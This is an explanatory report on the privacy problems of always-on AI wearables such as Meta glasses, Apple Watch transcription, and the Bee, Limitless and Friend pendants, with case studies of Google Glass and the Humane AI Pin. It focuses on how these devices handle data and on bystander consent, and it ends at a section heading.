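# Privacy as a barrier to always-on AI wearables

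## What always-on AI wearables record and where the data goes

Always-on AI wearables are glasses, pendants, pins, watches, rings and bands whose microphones, cameras or body sensors run for long stretches without a command for each recording. They pass what they pick up to AI models, which turn it into something the wearer can use, such as a meeting summary or an answer about the building across the street. At CES 2026, the consumer electronics trade show held in January, at least a dozen brands promoted small gadgets that record and transcribe the wearer's surroundings, according to Android Central's *CES 2026 laid out a Black Mirror future of wearable AI* (2026). In September Apple followed with watches that can take notes on nearby conversation. Meta added a third generation of its Ray-Ban camera glasses and an audio-only pair, according to Schoon's *Meta launches audio-only glasses and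 Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs* (2026).

These devices collect data about the wearer, who bought the device and accepted its terms. They also collect data about bystanders, meaning anyone else they record, including a friend across the table. European regulators have worried about both groups since at least 2014, according to *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium that CNIL, the French data protection authority, compiled for G7 privacy regulators.

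### Three ways of recording

"Always-on" means that the sensor runs continuously, but the device doesn't necessarily store any of the data. Products differ in what they store and what triggers them to store it.

Devices that record on command save nothing until the wearer presses a button or speaks a phrase. The Pebble Index 01, a ring with a microphone, works this way, and so does the Plaud NotePin S, a recorder worn as a pin, necklace or bracelet. Ray-Ban Meta glasses also take photos and video on command, and their assistant, Meta AI, starts at the words "Hey Meta". To catch that phrase, the glasses have to process sound all the time and discard whatever doesn't match, so their microphone is always on even though they record only on command. *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a question-and-answer sheet for Sunglass Hut's shop staff, states that the glasses "do not use continuous listening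 by default", which is true only in a narrow sense.

A rolling buffer holds the last few seconds or minutes of sound, constantly overwriting old sound with new unless the wearer or the software saves it. Apple's Live Rewind, on the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4, is a current example. The wearer double-presses the dial on the side of the watch to read a transcript of what people nearby said in the last 15 seconds, or about 37 words at an ordinary 150 words a minute. As Android Authority pointed out, the watch can only do this if it already has that audio in some form. The watch chimes to alert people nearby, but only after they have spoken the words on the screen.

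Continuous capture means that a device runs for hours and keeps some record of the whole period. SwitchBot's MindClip, an 18-gram clip, records all of the wearer's conversations and sends them to the cloud for transcription and summary. Apple's Siri Recap also captures continuously, but it keeps summaries of the day's conversations and no sound. The wearer can schedule it by time or place. Siri Recap and Apple's Live Rewind first appeared in a developer beta on 3 November 2026, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026), and Apple is not offering them in the EU at first.

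Continuous camera capture is still mostly experimental. Motorola's Project Maxwell, a pendant that records nearby sound and video at all times, is a proof of concept. Meta is reportedly testing a "super sensing" mode for glasses that would take a photo every few seconds and capture ambient audio (Android Authority, *Thought Meta's smart glasses were creepy?*, 2026). Current Meta glasses can already listen continuously during a "live AI" session, until the wearer pauses or ends it.

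Body sensors that track sleep have to take measurements all night. Their readings can reveal more than they were collected to measure. European regulators cited in the CNIL compendium warn that motion sensors alone can support inferences about mood, physical health and driving habits.

### The path of one recording

People near a wearer of Ray-Ban Meta glasses are unlikely to start a voice recording, but their speech can easily end up in one. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took apart a first-generation pair for a 53-page report of September 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the investigators found five microphones, a 12-megapixel camera and 32 gigabytes of storage. They also found that the wake phrase worked almost exclusively in the wearer's own voice, with rare false starts caused by similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis". Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025)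 counts any background sound during a voice interaction as part of that interaction, which can include a friend talking while the wearer asks Meta AI a question.

The glasses send the request to the Meta AI app on the wearer's phone. The Hamburg investigators found a log there with a timestamp for every voice command and the text of the assistant's reply. They could not follow the data much further, because the app encrypts most of its traffic with Meta's servers. Meta's own account is therefore the main source on what happens on those servers.

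By that account, Meta transcribes the audio, answers the request and stores both audio and transcript by default for up to a year. If its systems detect that the wearer woke the assistant by accident, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days of detecting the mistake. According to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, wearers in the United States can no longer refuse this storage, though those in the EU can.

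A photo taken with Meta's AI glasses stays on the wearer's phone by default, and Meta does not train on it. If the wearer asks Meta AI about the photo, or turns on cloud processing and the photo goes to Meta's servers, the company can use it to improve its products, according to an email to owners reported by MacRumors (2025). Some actions, such as sending a photo by voice, may also require a temporary copy in Meta's cloud. Meta deletes that copy after 30 days, according to its *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*, and the wearer can switch the feature off.

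Meta also employs trained reviewers who listen to stored recordings and check, for instance, whether the glasses played the next song when the wearer asked. Meta first changes the pitch of the voices, which makes speakers harder to recognize but leaves their words intact. Contractors also sometimes review images that wearers share with Meta AI, which has led to a class action in California.

The last step is training, a secondary use in which Meta takes recordings made to answer questions and uses them to improve its speech technology. The wearer can delete recordings and transcripts in the app, and Meta promises not to use them for improvement after that. But the Hamburg investigators found that clearing the chat history leaves the same queries in a separate voice activity log under a different menu, and that withdrawing consent to storage stops new recordings without erasing old ones. Deleting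 a recording also doesn't reliably remove its data from a model that Meta has already trained. The Hamburg report cites a 2024 opinion of the EU's data protection regulators that personal data can become embedded in a model's parameters, and that later users can sometimes extract it.

Apple designed Siri Recap to limit what leaves the wearer's devices and who can read it. Sound enters a sealed compartment of the watch's chip, the Secure Exclave, which neither the operating system nor apps can read. The watch encrypts the audio and sends it to a matching compartment on the iPhone, which transcribes it and condenses the transcript to less than half its length. Only the condensed text and some contextual information go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests. A model there writes the summary and sends it back. According to Apple, the chip deletes the audio as soon as it has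 processed it, the servers store nothing, and nobody at the company can read the text, which would rule out human review and training. The wearer can set summaries to be deleted automatically after up to seven days, or save, edit and export them to other apps.

These are Apple's own statements about features still in beta, though it does invite outside experts to verify the server part. Apple also says that "no recording exists". The blog post *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the system must hold a transcript to have enough context for a summary, and that a transcript is a type of recording even if nobody stores it afterwards. Apple's description confirms that the iPhone transcribes the conversation before condensing it, so the remaining dispute is over whether a short-lived transcript counts as a recording.

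### What a day amounts to

This example uses assumed but ordinary values and doesn't describe any particular product. The wearer is awake for 16 hours, and people within earshot speak for three of them at 150 words a minute.

| What the device keeps | Assumption | Size for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 5 Mbit/s for 16 hours | about 36 GB |
| Audio | 24 kbit/s for 16 hours | about 173 MB |
| Transcript | 27,000 words at 6 bytes each | about 160 kB |

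All-day audio is practical long before all-day video. One day of video would overflow the 32 gigabytes of memory in the glasses that the Hamburg investigators dismantled, while the same memory would hold about six months of audio. Continuous recording would also drain the battery of smart glasses quickly, as SiliconANGLE noted about Meta's super-sensing plans. An older report, Mixed's *Meta reportedly planning to add facial recognition to Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, gave a limit of 30 minutes at a time for live AI. Still photos avoid some of these limits. Taking one every five seconds produces 11,520 in a 16-hour day, and at an assumed 200 kB each they take up 2.3 GB, which today's glasses could easily store. So the lack of all-day video protects bystanders less than it may seem to.

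A company or a wearer gives up little by deleting the audio, because the transcript contains almost everything that people said at about a thousandth of the size. Deleting the audio removes tone, background noise and the sound of each voice. That improves privacy, since a voice can identify its owner, but it does not help someone who worries that they confided a diagnosis or criticized their boss. A year of transcripts takes up about 59 MB, less than six hours of audio would, and software can search it in an instant. A promise not to keep the audio is therefore much weaker than a promise not to keep what people said. Siri Recap falls between the two, since it discards the transcript as well but keeps the gist.

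### Why the wearer cannot consent for a bystander

For the wearer, privacy mostly depends on what the company, a thief or a court could get hold of. Encryption, settings and delete buttons address that risk, some better than others. Bystanders face the same risk, but they may also want privacy from the wearer. For example, Apple's end-to-end encryption lets only the wearer open a summary. This keeps a friend's café conversation from Apple, but doesn't help if the friend would rather the wearer had no written notes of it. *New Apple Watches have ears* similarly notes that Apple has always concentrated on its customers' privacy, while these features affect people who aren't customers.

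Consent means giving permission for the use of your information once you know what will happen to it. When a wearer accepts an app's terms, a friend they record hasn't been told what will happen to the recording and hasn't agreed to it. The friend also has no account, log or delete button. Makers generally leave this problem to the wearer. Sunglass Hut's sheet makes users responsible for getting consent before they take a photo or video, and Apple asks Siri Recap users to consider those around them when a conversation might be private.

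Whether a wearer can realistically ask for consent depends on who is nearby. A wearer can ask one friend, and could ask everyone in a meeting, though it would be somewhat awkward. Asking everyone on a railway platform is impossible. The CNIL compendium acknowledges that getting consent from people in the background of a recording can be "practically impossible". It adds that people who don't know about a recording will not use their legal rights to see it or have it erased.

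An all-day recorder gives bystanders no warning or chance to object, unlike a phone in a raised hand. Luca Rossi, an executive at Lenovo, Motorola's parent company, compared wearing an AI device to "going around with a phone with a camera". He has a point, since strangers already film one another every day without asking. But Android Central's reviewer argued that people who notice an AI pin will assume it is recording all the time, and will be as uneasy as if someone were pointing a phone at them.

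### Legal terms

US wiretapping and eavesdropping laws on recording consent differ from state to state. One-party consent lets any participant record a conversation, and all-party consent requires every participant to agree. Both rules are written for situations where the person recording is part of the conversation, but a microphone that runs all day may also record conversations its wearer isn't part of.

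The other terms come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A controller decides why and how to process personal data and carries the legal duties. For smart glasses, the controller can be the wearer, the manufacturer, the AI service provider or several of them jointly, according to the *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted in October. The household exemption frees individuals from the GDPR when they act for purely personal purposes, such as sending a video to one relative, but it does not exempt the company whose product they use.

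Biometric data are measurements of a body or voice that can identify a person, such as a face template or a voiceprint, although legal definitions vary. Under the GDPR, a photo of a face counts as biometric data only when software processes it to recognize someone. Body signals are a wider group that includes heart rate, sleep and movement. They can reveal much about a person's health, whether or not they identify the person.

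## Google Glass and the Humane AI Pin: two early failures

Google Glass, which Google sold to consumers from 2013 to 2015, was a glasses frame with a camera and a small screen above one eye. The Humane AI Pin, which Humane shipped from April 2024 until early 2025, was a clip-on voice assistant with a camera, worn on clothes. Both recorded only on command, so neither was fully always-on, but they raised the same problem of bystander consent as always-on devices. There is some evidence that privacy concerns caused Glass to fail, but very little that they caused the Pin to fail.

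### Google Glass

Glass cost $1,500, according to Digital Trends, and its first users were testers in the United States whom Google called Explorers. It had a camera, a microphone, GPS and an internet connection. To take a photo or start a video, the wearer pressed a button on the frame or spoke a command.

The 5 Point Cafe, a Seattle bar, banned Glass in March 2013, before the device went on sale. The owner, Dave Meinert, admitted that his announcement was partly a joke for Facebook, according to MyNorthwest's *Seattle bar steps up as first to ban Google glasses* (2013). But the bar already stopped customers from filming one another, and Meinert said people went there to "be not known". Digital Trends objected that anyone with a smartphone could film there too, which is true, but a bartender can see a phone in someone's hand.

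In October 2014, two US film industry bodies announced a "zero-tolerance policy" on recording during films, which Mangalindan (2014), in *Movie theaters*, described as part of their anti-piracy rules. The policy covered phones and watches as well as glasses, and cinemas were free to ignore it, according to *US theaters advised to ban 'smart' watches and glasses* (2014). Engadget's *Movie theaters ban Google Glass and other camera-toting wearables* (2014) reported that many cinemas were already hostile to Glass. Because the policy was meant to protect film studios rather than other cinemagoers, it's weak evidence about privacy.

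Regulators objected to Glass on privacy grounds. On 18 June 2013, Canada's privacy commissioner, Jennifer Stoddart, and 36 of her Canadian and foreign counterparts sent a joint letter to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2013). They complained that they knew Glass mainly from media reports and Google's own publicity, because Google had not approached most of them. They also mentioned fears of "ubiquitous surveillance of individuals by other individuals", a worry bystanders would have about the wearer as well as the company. A privacy group in the US Congress had written to Page a month earlier, according to Digital Trends.

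The letter contained eight questions. The regulators wanted to know how Glass complied with data protection law, what safeguards Google and app developers were adding, what data Google collected and shared, and how it would use them. They also asked about face recognition and the secret collection of information about other people. Finally, they asked Google to share any privacy risk assessment and to let them test the device.

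Peter Fleischer, Google's global privacy counsel, answered nine days later in a letter that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2013) also published. He wrote that Google would not approve face recognition apps for Glass "at this time" because it had long promised not to add the technology without strong privacy protections. Developers also had to keep the screen on while the camera was recording. Fleischer argued that people nearby could see the lit screen and notice the wearer speaking or touching the frame. He did not say what data Google collected through Glass or address the requests for a risk assessment or a test. He mentioned the consent of Glass users but no one else's.

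Google's ban on face recognition apps is the clearest case of privacy concerns changing what Glass could do. The joint letter can't have caused the ban, though, since the regulators already knew about it when they wrote.

Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015. It brought the device back for workplaces in 2017 as Glass Enterprise Edition and ended that line in 2023. Privacy could explain the retreat to business customers, since an employer can set rules for the camera and tell everyone about them. But the retreat could equally have commercial explanations. CNIL's compendium describes smart glasses that help warehouse workers find items and let a surgeon stream an operation to a distant expert. In jobs like these, keeping workers' hands free is worth money to the employer, who pays for the device.

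### What café customers minded

While Glass was still in testing, Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno studied how people in cafés reacted to a mock-up of a similar device (*In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, 2014). One researcher sat working in video-viewing glasses with a non-working camera attached, while another sat nearby and later interviewed customers. Over three and a half months in spring and summer 2013, they held 12 sessions in eight cafés and interviewed 31 people.

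Sixteen of the 31 people were indifferent to being near such glasses, 12 reacted negatively and one reacted positively. Six expressed more than one of these feelings. Eleven had not particularly noticed the glasses, even though the researchers favored people who seemed likely to have seen them.

People who didn't mind often said that phones and security cameras already filmed them everywhere. Those who saw a difference mostly said the glasses were less noticeable. Sixteen people said bystanders might not realize the glasses were recording, and one dance student asked, "Does it blink?" A philosophy student said he "would be surprised if their cameras aren't always on", and a button on the frame won't reassure anyone who assumes that.

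Objections also depended on where people were, what they were doing and where the footage might end up. A foster parent worried that someone might identify the children in her care. A woman who worked in social services feared that online footage could help abusive ex-partners find victims of domestic violence. A retired marine biologist said he would judge the wearer by appearance and not mind if the man looked ordinary.

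Of 31 people, 17 wanted wearers to ask permission before recording them, though some of those 17 thought this impractical. Seven didn't care or preferred not to be asked, and the other seven gave no usable answer. Twelve were interested in a device that would block others from recording them, six were not, and 13 gave no usable answer.

These counts are rough, as Denning and colleagues stress. They did not draw a random sample, and they left out people absorbed in laptops or deep conversation. They also asked directly whether people would want a wearer to seek permission, a question that is easy to say yes to. The answers suggest widespread unease, well short of outright opposition, but unease can be enough to make a device unpleasant to wear. If the same shares held in a café with 30 customers, about a dozen would dislike the glasses, and a complaint from just one of them could make the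 wearer uncomfortable.

Some of the unease might also have faded with time. Eight people said bystanders would not expect glasses to record because such devices were rare, and one of them thought people would come to expect it if the glasses became popular.

### The Humane AI Pin

The former Apple employees Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno founded Humane and made privacy a selling point of the Pin. In its launch announcement, Humane (2023) promised that the device "only activates upon user engagement". The wearer touched it to start, and because it had no wake phrase, it didn't have to process sound all the time, unlike Ray-Ban Meta glasses. A dedicated privacy chip controlled a lamp called the Trust Light, which came on when any sensor was active. TechCrunch noted at the launch that recording by such devices had become a point of contention for privacy advocates, but suggested that services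 like Facebook might have made many people used to it.

The Pin cost $699, plus a compulsory $24 a month for mobile service, AI and storage. That comes to $987 for the first year.

Humane's founders warned their staff to expect disappointing reviews, according to The Star's *‘This is going to be painful’* (2024), and the reviews in April 2024 were disappointing. Marques Brownlee, an influential YouTube reviewer, called the Pin "the worst product I've ever reviewed". Wong's review, *Humane’s Ai Pin Isn't Ready to Replace Your Phone*, was one of the kinder ones, but he waited up to six seconds for the weather. The Pin also described the trees outside his window at 1:29 a.m., when his blinds were down. It had no timers, calendar or navigation, and it overheated at least a dozen times in little more than a week.

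Other reviewers had similar complaints. According to Gizmodo, Brownlee once saw the Pin drain a spare battery in two hours of light use. Tan's *The Humane AI Pin's laser display was so hot* cites a New York Times report that Humane's staff had often chilled the device with ice packs before showing it to investors. The list of drawbacks in TechRadar's *Humane AI Pin review roundup* includes overheating, frustration in everyday use, the lack of a phone connection and unreliable AI, but not privacy.

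Wong had also worn Glass in 2013, so his review is a rare firsthand comparison of the two devices. Glass had drawn a crowd wherever he went. With the Pin, a handful of people stared, and he suspected that some of them worried he was recording. One man in a shopping mall stopped abruptly to look at him. The staring made Wong a little uncomfortable, but the only stranger who spoke to him about the Pin was a pizzeria cashier, who asked whether it worked. Wong blamed the scorn for Glass on its prominent camera at eye level, and thought the insult "Glasshole" had doomed the device.

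Humane hoped to sell 100,000 Pins in the first year. It had about 10,000 orders by early April, around the time the reviews appeared, according to Engadget's *Humane is said to be seeking a $1 billion buyout*. In August, The Verge published internal sales data that, according to Quartz's summary, showed the company had shipped only about 10,000 Pins and accessories. Customers returned more Pins than they bought between May and August. The blogger Gruber (2024) quotes The Verge as reporting that customers still had around 8,000 units in June and closer to 7,000 in August.

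Published figures for Humane AI Pin returns don't quite agree. Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell* put returns at 3,000. MacRumors' *Returns of Humane AI Pin Outpacing Sales* (2024) gave sales of about $9 million and returns of $1 million, which would cover only about 1,430 Pins at full price. Humane disputed the figures. A later recall of the Pin's charging case as a fire hazard provides an independent check on how many Pins shipped. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Humane Recalls Charge Case Accessory for Ai Pin* (2024), the recall covered about 10,500 cases sold up to May 2024. Humane included the case with the complete Pin set and also sold it separately, so shipments of roughly 10,000 Pins are plausible.

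Humane cut the Pin's price to $499 in October 2024 (Fortune, 2025). In February 2025, HP announced that it would pay $116 million for Humane's software platform, engineers and more than 300 patents and patent applications (HP, 2025). Investors had put over $240 million into Humane. *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* (Nolan, 2025) reported that HP did not keep the Pin going.

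Humane gave owners ten days' notice. On 28 February, according to the notice that Gruber (2025) quotes, the Pins would lose their connection to Humane's servers and the company would permanently delete all customer data. Owners had to download any photos, videos and notes they wanted to keep before then. Humane refunded only Pins shipped on or after 15 November 2024. Owners of earlier Pins were left with a nearly useless device, since voice commands and AI answers depended on the servers. Humane gave checking the battery level as an example of a feature that would still work.

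For bystanders, deletion was probably the best outcome available, because it kept pictures of them from passing to a new company, though it depended on Humane keeping its word. For wearers, the shutdown showed that cloud processing carries a risk besides privacy, since they lost the device along with the data. According to Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?*, US law is unclear about how long a maker must support a connected product. In the closest earlier case, Nest Labs cut off a $300 home hub in 2016 but gave its customers full refunds.

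### Which explanation fits

| Explanation | Google Glass | Humane AI Pin |
|---|---|---|
| Social refusal | A bar ban before launch, a regulators' letter and a lasting insult | Stares, but little open hostility |
| Cost | $1,500 | $987 in the first year |
| Weak usefulness | Unclear benefit for ordinary buyers | Slow, unreliable answers and missing basic features |
| Battery and heat | Short battery life | 4 to 5 hours without the spare battery, and frequent overheating |

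The timing of the objections supports the view that privacy contributed to Glass's failure. The bar, the members of Congress and the regulators all objected in the first half of 2013, when few people had tried the device, so they weren't customers disappointed by flaws such as its short battery life. PhoneArena did mention the battery life, but as a reason to find the cinema ban odd.

The available evidence doesn't show how many sales Google lost because of these objections. Few people would have paid $1,500 for Glass even if everyone around them had welcomed it. Some people also had more than one reason to avoid it. A teacher in the café study found the glasses "creepy" because they could take pictures secretly. She also said she couldn't think of a reason to use them, an objection that removing the camera would not have addressed.

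People seem to have returned the Pin mainly because it worked badly, rather than over privacy. They had already accepted a wearable camera and paid for it. Some may have returned it because they felt awkward in public, as Wong briefly did, but heat, delays and wrong answers are much better documented. Orders had reached only a tenth of the annual target when the reviews came out, however, so many potential buyers had held back for other reasons, probably price and doubts about the idea, and possibly privacy.

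At most about 10,000 Pins were in use, so very few people ever sat next to one, and the lack of a backlash doesn't mean that the public accepted it. Glass is therefore better evidence that privacy can hold back a wearable, because people who had no interest in buying it objected to it. But glasses with a camera at the same height on the face sell far better today, so Glass isn't evidence that the barrier is permanent.

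## Pendants that listen all day: Friend, Limitless and Bee

The makers of Friend, the Limitless Pendant and Bee designed the microphone to stay on through the day, whereas the Humane AI Pin recorded nothing until the wearer touched it. Friend is a pendant whose chatbot companion comments on what is going on around the wearer. The other two turn conversations into notes. The Limitless Pendant clips to clothing or hangs from a lanyard, and Bee is a wristband that also clips to clothing.

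Amazon agreed to buy Bee in July 2025, and Meta bought Limitless that December. Customers who had trusted a small startup with their conversations then had to decide whether to trust a much larger company with them.

### What each company keeps

Friend's microphone picks up everything around the wearer by default. The wearer can hold down the pendant to ask a question, but the chatbot also sends messages unprompted. Avi Schiffmann, the company's founder, told Fortune (2025) that "context" made Friend special compared with other chatbots. Friend tells users in its app that it deletes recordings after processing, according to Tom's Guide's *I wore Friend, the AI companion that listens all day*.

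The Teenager Today's *A Friend Around Your Neck* adds that Friend keeps no audio or transcripts beyond the chatbot's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and that the data is end-to-end encrypted, which should mean only the wearer can read it. But the article also says Friend is powered by AI from Anthropic, an outside company. The AI has to read a conversation to respond to it, so the data probably isn't end-to-end encrypted in the strict sense.

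Limitless sold a searchable archive. Its pendant recorded conversations, and a companion app produced transcripts and summaries from them.

Bee promises to delete audio immediately after processing it. It also promises not to sell customers' data, share it with third parties or use it to train AI models. Bee advertises "perfect recall of your interactions", which is consistent with deleting the audio because Bee keeps text.

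Keeping text but not audio can cause its own problems. In *Bee Here Now*, Siegler (2026) describes a dispute with a hotel that charged him for a drink he hadn't ordered. Bee's summary of his conversation with the bartender matched his memory, though he admits that such summaries may not be fully accurate. If Bee deletes the audio, as the company promises, neither he nor the bartender could have checked the summary against what they said. Siegler also mentions that Bee can make recordings, which contradicts that promise unless he means transcripts.

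During setup, Bee learns to recognize the wearer's voice. That requires storing some measurement of the voice, which would usually count as biometric data. Siegler found that Bee also identified his family members, including their names, although he had never registered their voices. It could have picked up the names from conversation, but it would probably need a voice profile of each relative to recognize them from one day to the next.

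| | Friend | Limitless Pendant | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Messages and, since 2026, spoken replies | Transcripts and searchable summaries | Transcripts, summaries and suggested tasks |
| How long it lasts | 30 days, or longer for $9.99 a month | Unlimited plan, free since the sale to Meta | 14 days, or without limit for $11.99 a month |
| Light | On whenever it listens | White while recording | On while recording |
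| Status in late 2026 | Second version launched in July at $249 | Closed to new customers | New wristband on sale at $75 |

Friend and Bee both charge for longer storage, so wearers who don't pay have smaller archives. That is good for bystanders, but both companies earn more when customers keep more data.

### How bystanders find out

Limitless did the most to inform bystanders. Its help page for them, *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant* (Liou), explains that a white light is on during recording and that people can ask the wearer to turn the device off. The company's terms of service required wearers to notify everyone they recorded and get their consent, which Limitless also called "just the right thing to do." But the company had no obvious way to learn that a wearer had ignored the rule, and a stranger would have to recognize the pendant to look up the help page.

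Friend's light stays on as long as the device is listening. People constantly asked the Tom's Guide reviewer about the pendant, and some took it for a fashion statement, a microphone or a health device. Most of those guesses would not have led anyone to watch what they said.

When Amazon agreed to buy Bee, the light on its device turned red if the wearer muted the microphone and gave no signal during recording, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening*. Bee now says the light is green during recording and off otherwise, which is an improvement for bystanders who know what the green light means.

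Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud division, still considers the newest Bee devices inadequate. He told Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*, that the consent prompt and light alert the wearer, not the people being recorded. Amazon pointed to an automatic shutoff and to reminders to ask permission, but the reminders also go to the wearer. The shutoff triggers after a set period without sound, such as 10 or 15 minutes, according to Rao (2026), in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*. This saves battery and limits accidental recording but doesn't protect anyone who is still talking.

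Bee once planned to record only people who had consented, according to eWeek. Such a filter would have to recognize each voice before deciding whether to keep it, so it would still process the voices of people who refused. A Bee representative told Larry's World, in *Wearing a device that listens to everything you say and hear*, that the device concentrates mostly on the wearer's voice, but acknowledged that it also takes in the surrounding context.

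Halo X, announced in August 2025, is a pair of glasses with the same always-listening design. The glasses listen to conversations and display relevant information to the wearer, according to Biometric Update's *Harvard duo behind facial recognition glasses launching always-on speech recording*. Crouse (2025) reported in *These AI Smart Glasses Are Always Recording* that Halo, the startup behind them, had raised $1 million and planned no light to tell passers-by about the recording. Halo said it would delete the audio after transcribing it, as Bee does. The Deep View noted that twelve US states require all-party consent, and argued that leaving out the camera only makes the surveillance harder to detect. Glasses without a visible camera or light give passers-by no reason to ask about them, whereas a pendant might.

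### The case for listening all day

The makers mainly present these devices as memory aids. Limitless suggested using its pendant for lectures, meetings, moments with family and errands that come up in passing. Amazon's examples are a student who turns lecture notes into a study plan and a salesperson who turns a client meeting into next steps. Bee's *Our mission is to build personal AI that puts people first* argues that AI can only serve people fully if it learns from "the texture of our lives" as well as from commands.

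A recorder with a button would be enough for lectures and meetings, because people know when they start and the wearer could ask for permission at the beginning. Continuous listening is most useful for conversations that turn out to matter later, but these are also the ones where consent is hardest to get. When Siegler talked to the bartender, the dispute hadn't happened yet, so he had no reason to press a button or ask for consent.

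People with hearing or attention difficulties could benefit more than most. Someone who misheard an instruction or lost track of a long conversation could read the transcript later without asking again. Live captions would be more useful to someone who can't follow speech at all. Wearers with a medical need might also find it easier to explain the device to the people around them, though doing so could mean disclosing a condition.

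How well the devices work also matters. Siegler was "honestly shocked" by how good Bee was. A Fortune reporter was wearing Friend when her partner broke up with her, but when she asked it for advice, it told her it had caught only "fragments" and asked her to explain what had happened. She had let it listen to a very private conversation and got almost no help from it.

### Friend in the New York subway

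Friend is the best known of the three devices, mostly because of its advertising. On 25 September 2025 the company launched a subway campaign costing at least a million dollars. The campaign included 11,000 cards in train cars and 1,000 platform posters, according to a Business Insider count cited in *Friend Pendant Sparks AI Wearable Privacy Debate*, a post on the blog of AI CERTS, a training company. Friend had already spent $1.8 million of its $2.5 million in funding on the web address friend.com, according to Popa (2026), in *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*.

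Critics tore down or defaced many of the posters. One message was that "computers and corporations don't want to be your friend", the CNN reporter Clare Duffy said in *Terms of Service with Clare Duffy*. She thought the backlash reflected wider concerns about loneliness, surveillance and the environmental impact of AI.

Privacy was therefore one of several reasons to dislike Friend, and perhaps not the main one. The message Duffy quotes is about replacing human friends, and someone with no objection to a note-taking pendant could have written it. Most people who saw the posters had probably never met anyone wearing the device. They were reacting to the idea of it, like the Seattle bar that banned Google Glass before it went on sale.

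Amazon has been much quieter about Bee, which listens just as persistently. Siegler suspects the company is playing the device down for fear of a backlash. If so, the lack of defaced Bee posters reflects Amazon's limited marketing more than the public's willingness to accept the device.

Despite the reaction, Friend launched a second version with a speaker on 30 July 2026 and raised the price from $129 to $249. Wright (2026), in *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*, describes the new voice as mechanical. A pendant that talks is harder to mistake for jewelry, which may help bystanders, but it can also repeat the wearer's private information aloud. The relaunch shows that Schiffmann still saw a market, but it doesn't show how many people had bought the first version.

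### When the owner changes

Buyers of these devices judge the company as it is at the time, but their transcripts may still exist after it changes hands. A year of all-day transcripts can run to almost ten million words, and a new owner can acquire all of them at once, along with the power to propose new terms. A sale affects privacy even without a file transfer or a breach, because someone else now decides what happens to the data.

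Limitless announced its sale to Meta on 5 December 2025. It stopped selling the pendant that day but promised existing customers support until at least 5 December 2026 and a free Unlimited plan. The company also shut down Rewind, its older app for recording a computer's screen and sound, which stopped all recording on 19 December 2025.

Customers in Brazil, China, the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom lost the service on the day of the announcement, according to 9to5Mac. TechInformed reported that they had until 19 December to export their data, four days longer than Humane gave its customers. Legal risk is a plausible reason for the withdrawal, since all seven markets have general data protection laws. It can't be the whole explanation, because Canada and Japan also have such laws and aren't on the list.

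Everyone else had to accept a new privacy policy and new terms of service to keep using the pendant. Limitless assured customers that their data would "remain safe" whether they stayed or left, and offered tools for exporting and deleting it. But "safe" could mean protected from hackers without ruling out use by Meta. Customers had good reason to want a more specific promise, because Meta stores voice recordings from its own glasses by default and uses them to improve its products. Exporting the archive doesn't protect bystanders, because it leaves a copy of their words on the wearer's computer, where the company can't delete it.

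Bee's customers faced more uncertainty at first. In July 2025 an Amazon spokesperson promised to work with Bee on giving users more control, but did not promise to keep the policy against storing audio, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). According to the same article, Amazon had earlier given footage from its Ring security cameras to police without the owners' consent.

Amazon says it has kept that policy, and it has strengthened the protection of transcripts. Before the sale, Bee relied on various language models, such as ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, according to Larry's World. Now it runs the models itself in a protected environment called Bee Private Compute, where Amazon says nobody, including Amazon, can read the data.

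Bee engineer Korshakov (2026) explained how this works in *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence*. The customer's device manages the encryption key. Before giving the key to a server, it checks which software the server is running and whether that software appears in a public log. If the check succeeds, the server can decrypt the conversation and pass it to a model inside the same protected environment. Amazon could still change the software, but it would have to leave a record of the new version. AI Engineer (2026) cautions that identifying the software doesn't prove it is free of bugs, and notes that Korshakov left publishing the detailed protocol for later.

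The legal promises are less clear than the technical ones. The privacy page on Bee's website now contains Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2026), a general document that doesn't mention Bee and allows Amazon to use personal information to develop generative AI. But Bee's product page still rules out training. If the encryption works as described, Amazon can't train on the transcripts without changing the system, but customers should still be able to tell which promise applies.

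The notice does give older data some protection. When Amazon buys a business, customer information stays subject to that business's earlier privacy promises unless the customer agrees otherwise. But a company can make agreement a condition of keeping the service. Limitless customers had to accept new terms or lose the service, although those terms didn't necessarily loosen the rules for their old recordings.

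The Bee devices that Amazon launched on 15 October 2026 can recommend purchases as well as actions, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Launches New Bee 'Personal AI' Devices That Listen to Conversations* (2026). Only paying subscribers get Amazon shopping and full transcripts, though people who bought the older wristband before that date keep their existing features for free. Shopping suggestions give Amazon a commercial reason to want users to leave the microphone on, even though they don't require its staff to read anyone's conversations.

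Bystanders have no say when a company changes its terms. Under its notice, Amazon needs only the customer's consent to weaken earlier promises, and Limitless asked only its customers to accept new terms.

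## Apple Watch features that transcribe nearby conversation

Apple announced Live Rewind and Siri Recap on 9 September 2026, together with the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4. The features do roughly what Bee and the Limitless Pendant do, but on a product that many people already wear for other reasons. Apple has shipped more than 280 million watches, according to *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media. Only the two newest models can run the features, but even a small fraction of Apple's customers would far outnumber the buyers of the Humane AI Pin. Bystanders have no easy way to tell a listening watch from an ordinary one.

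### What each feature processes and keeps

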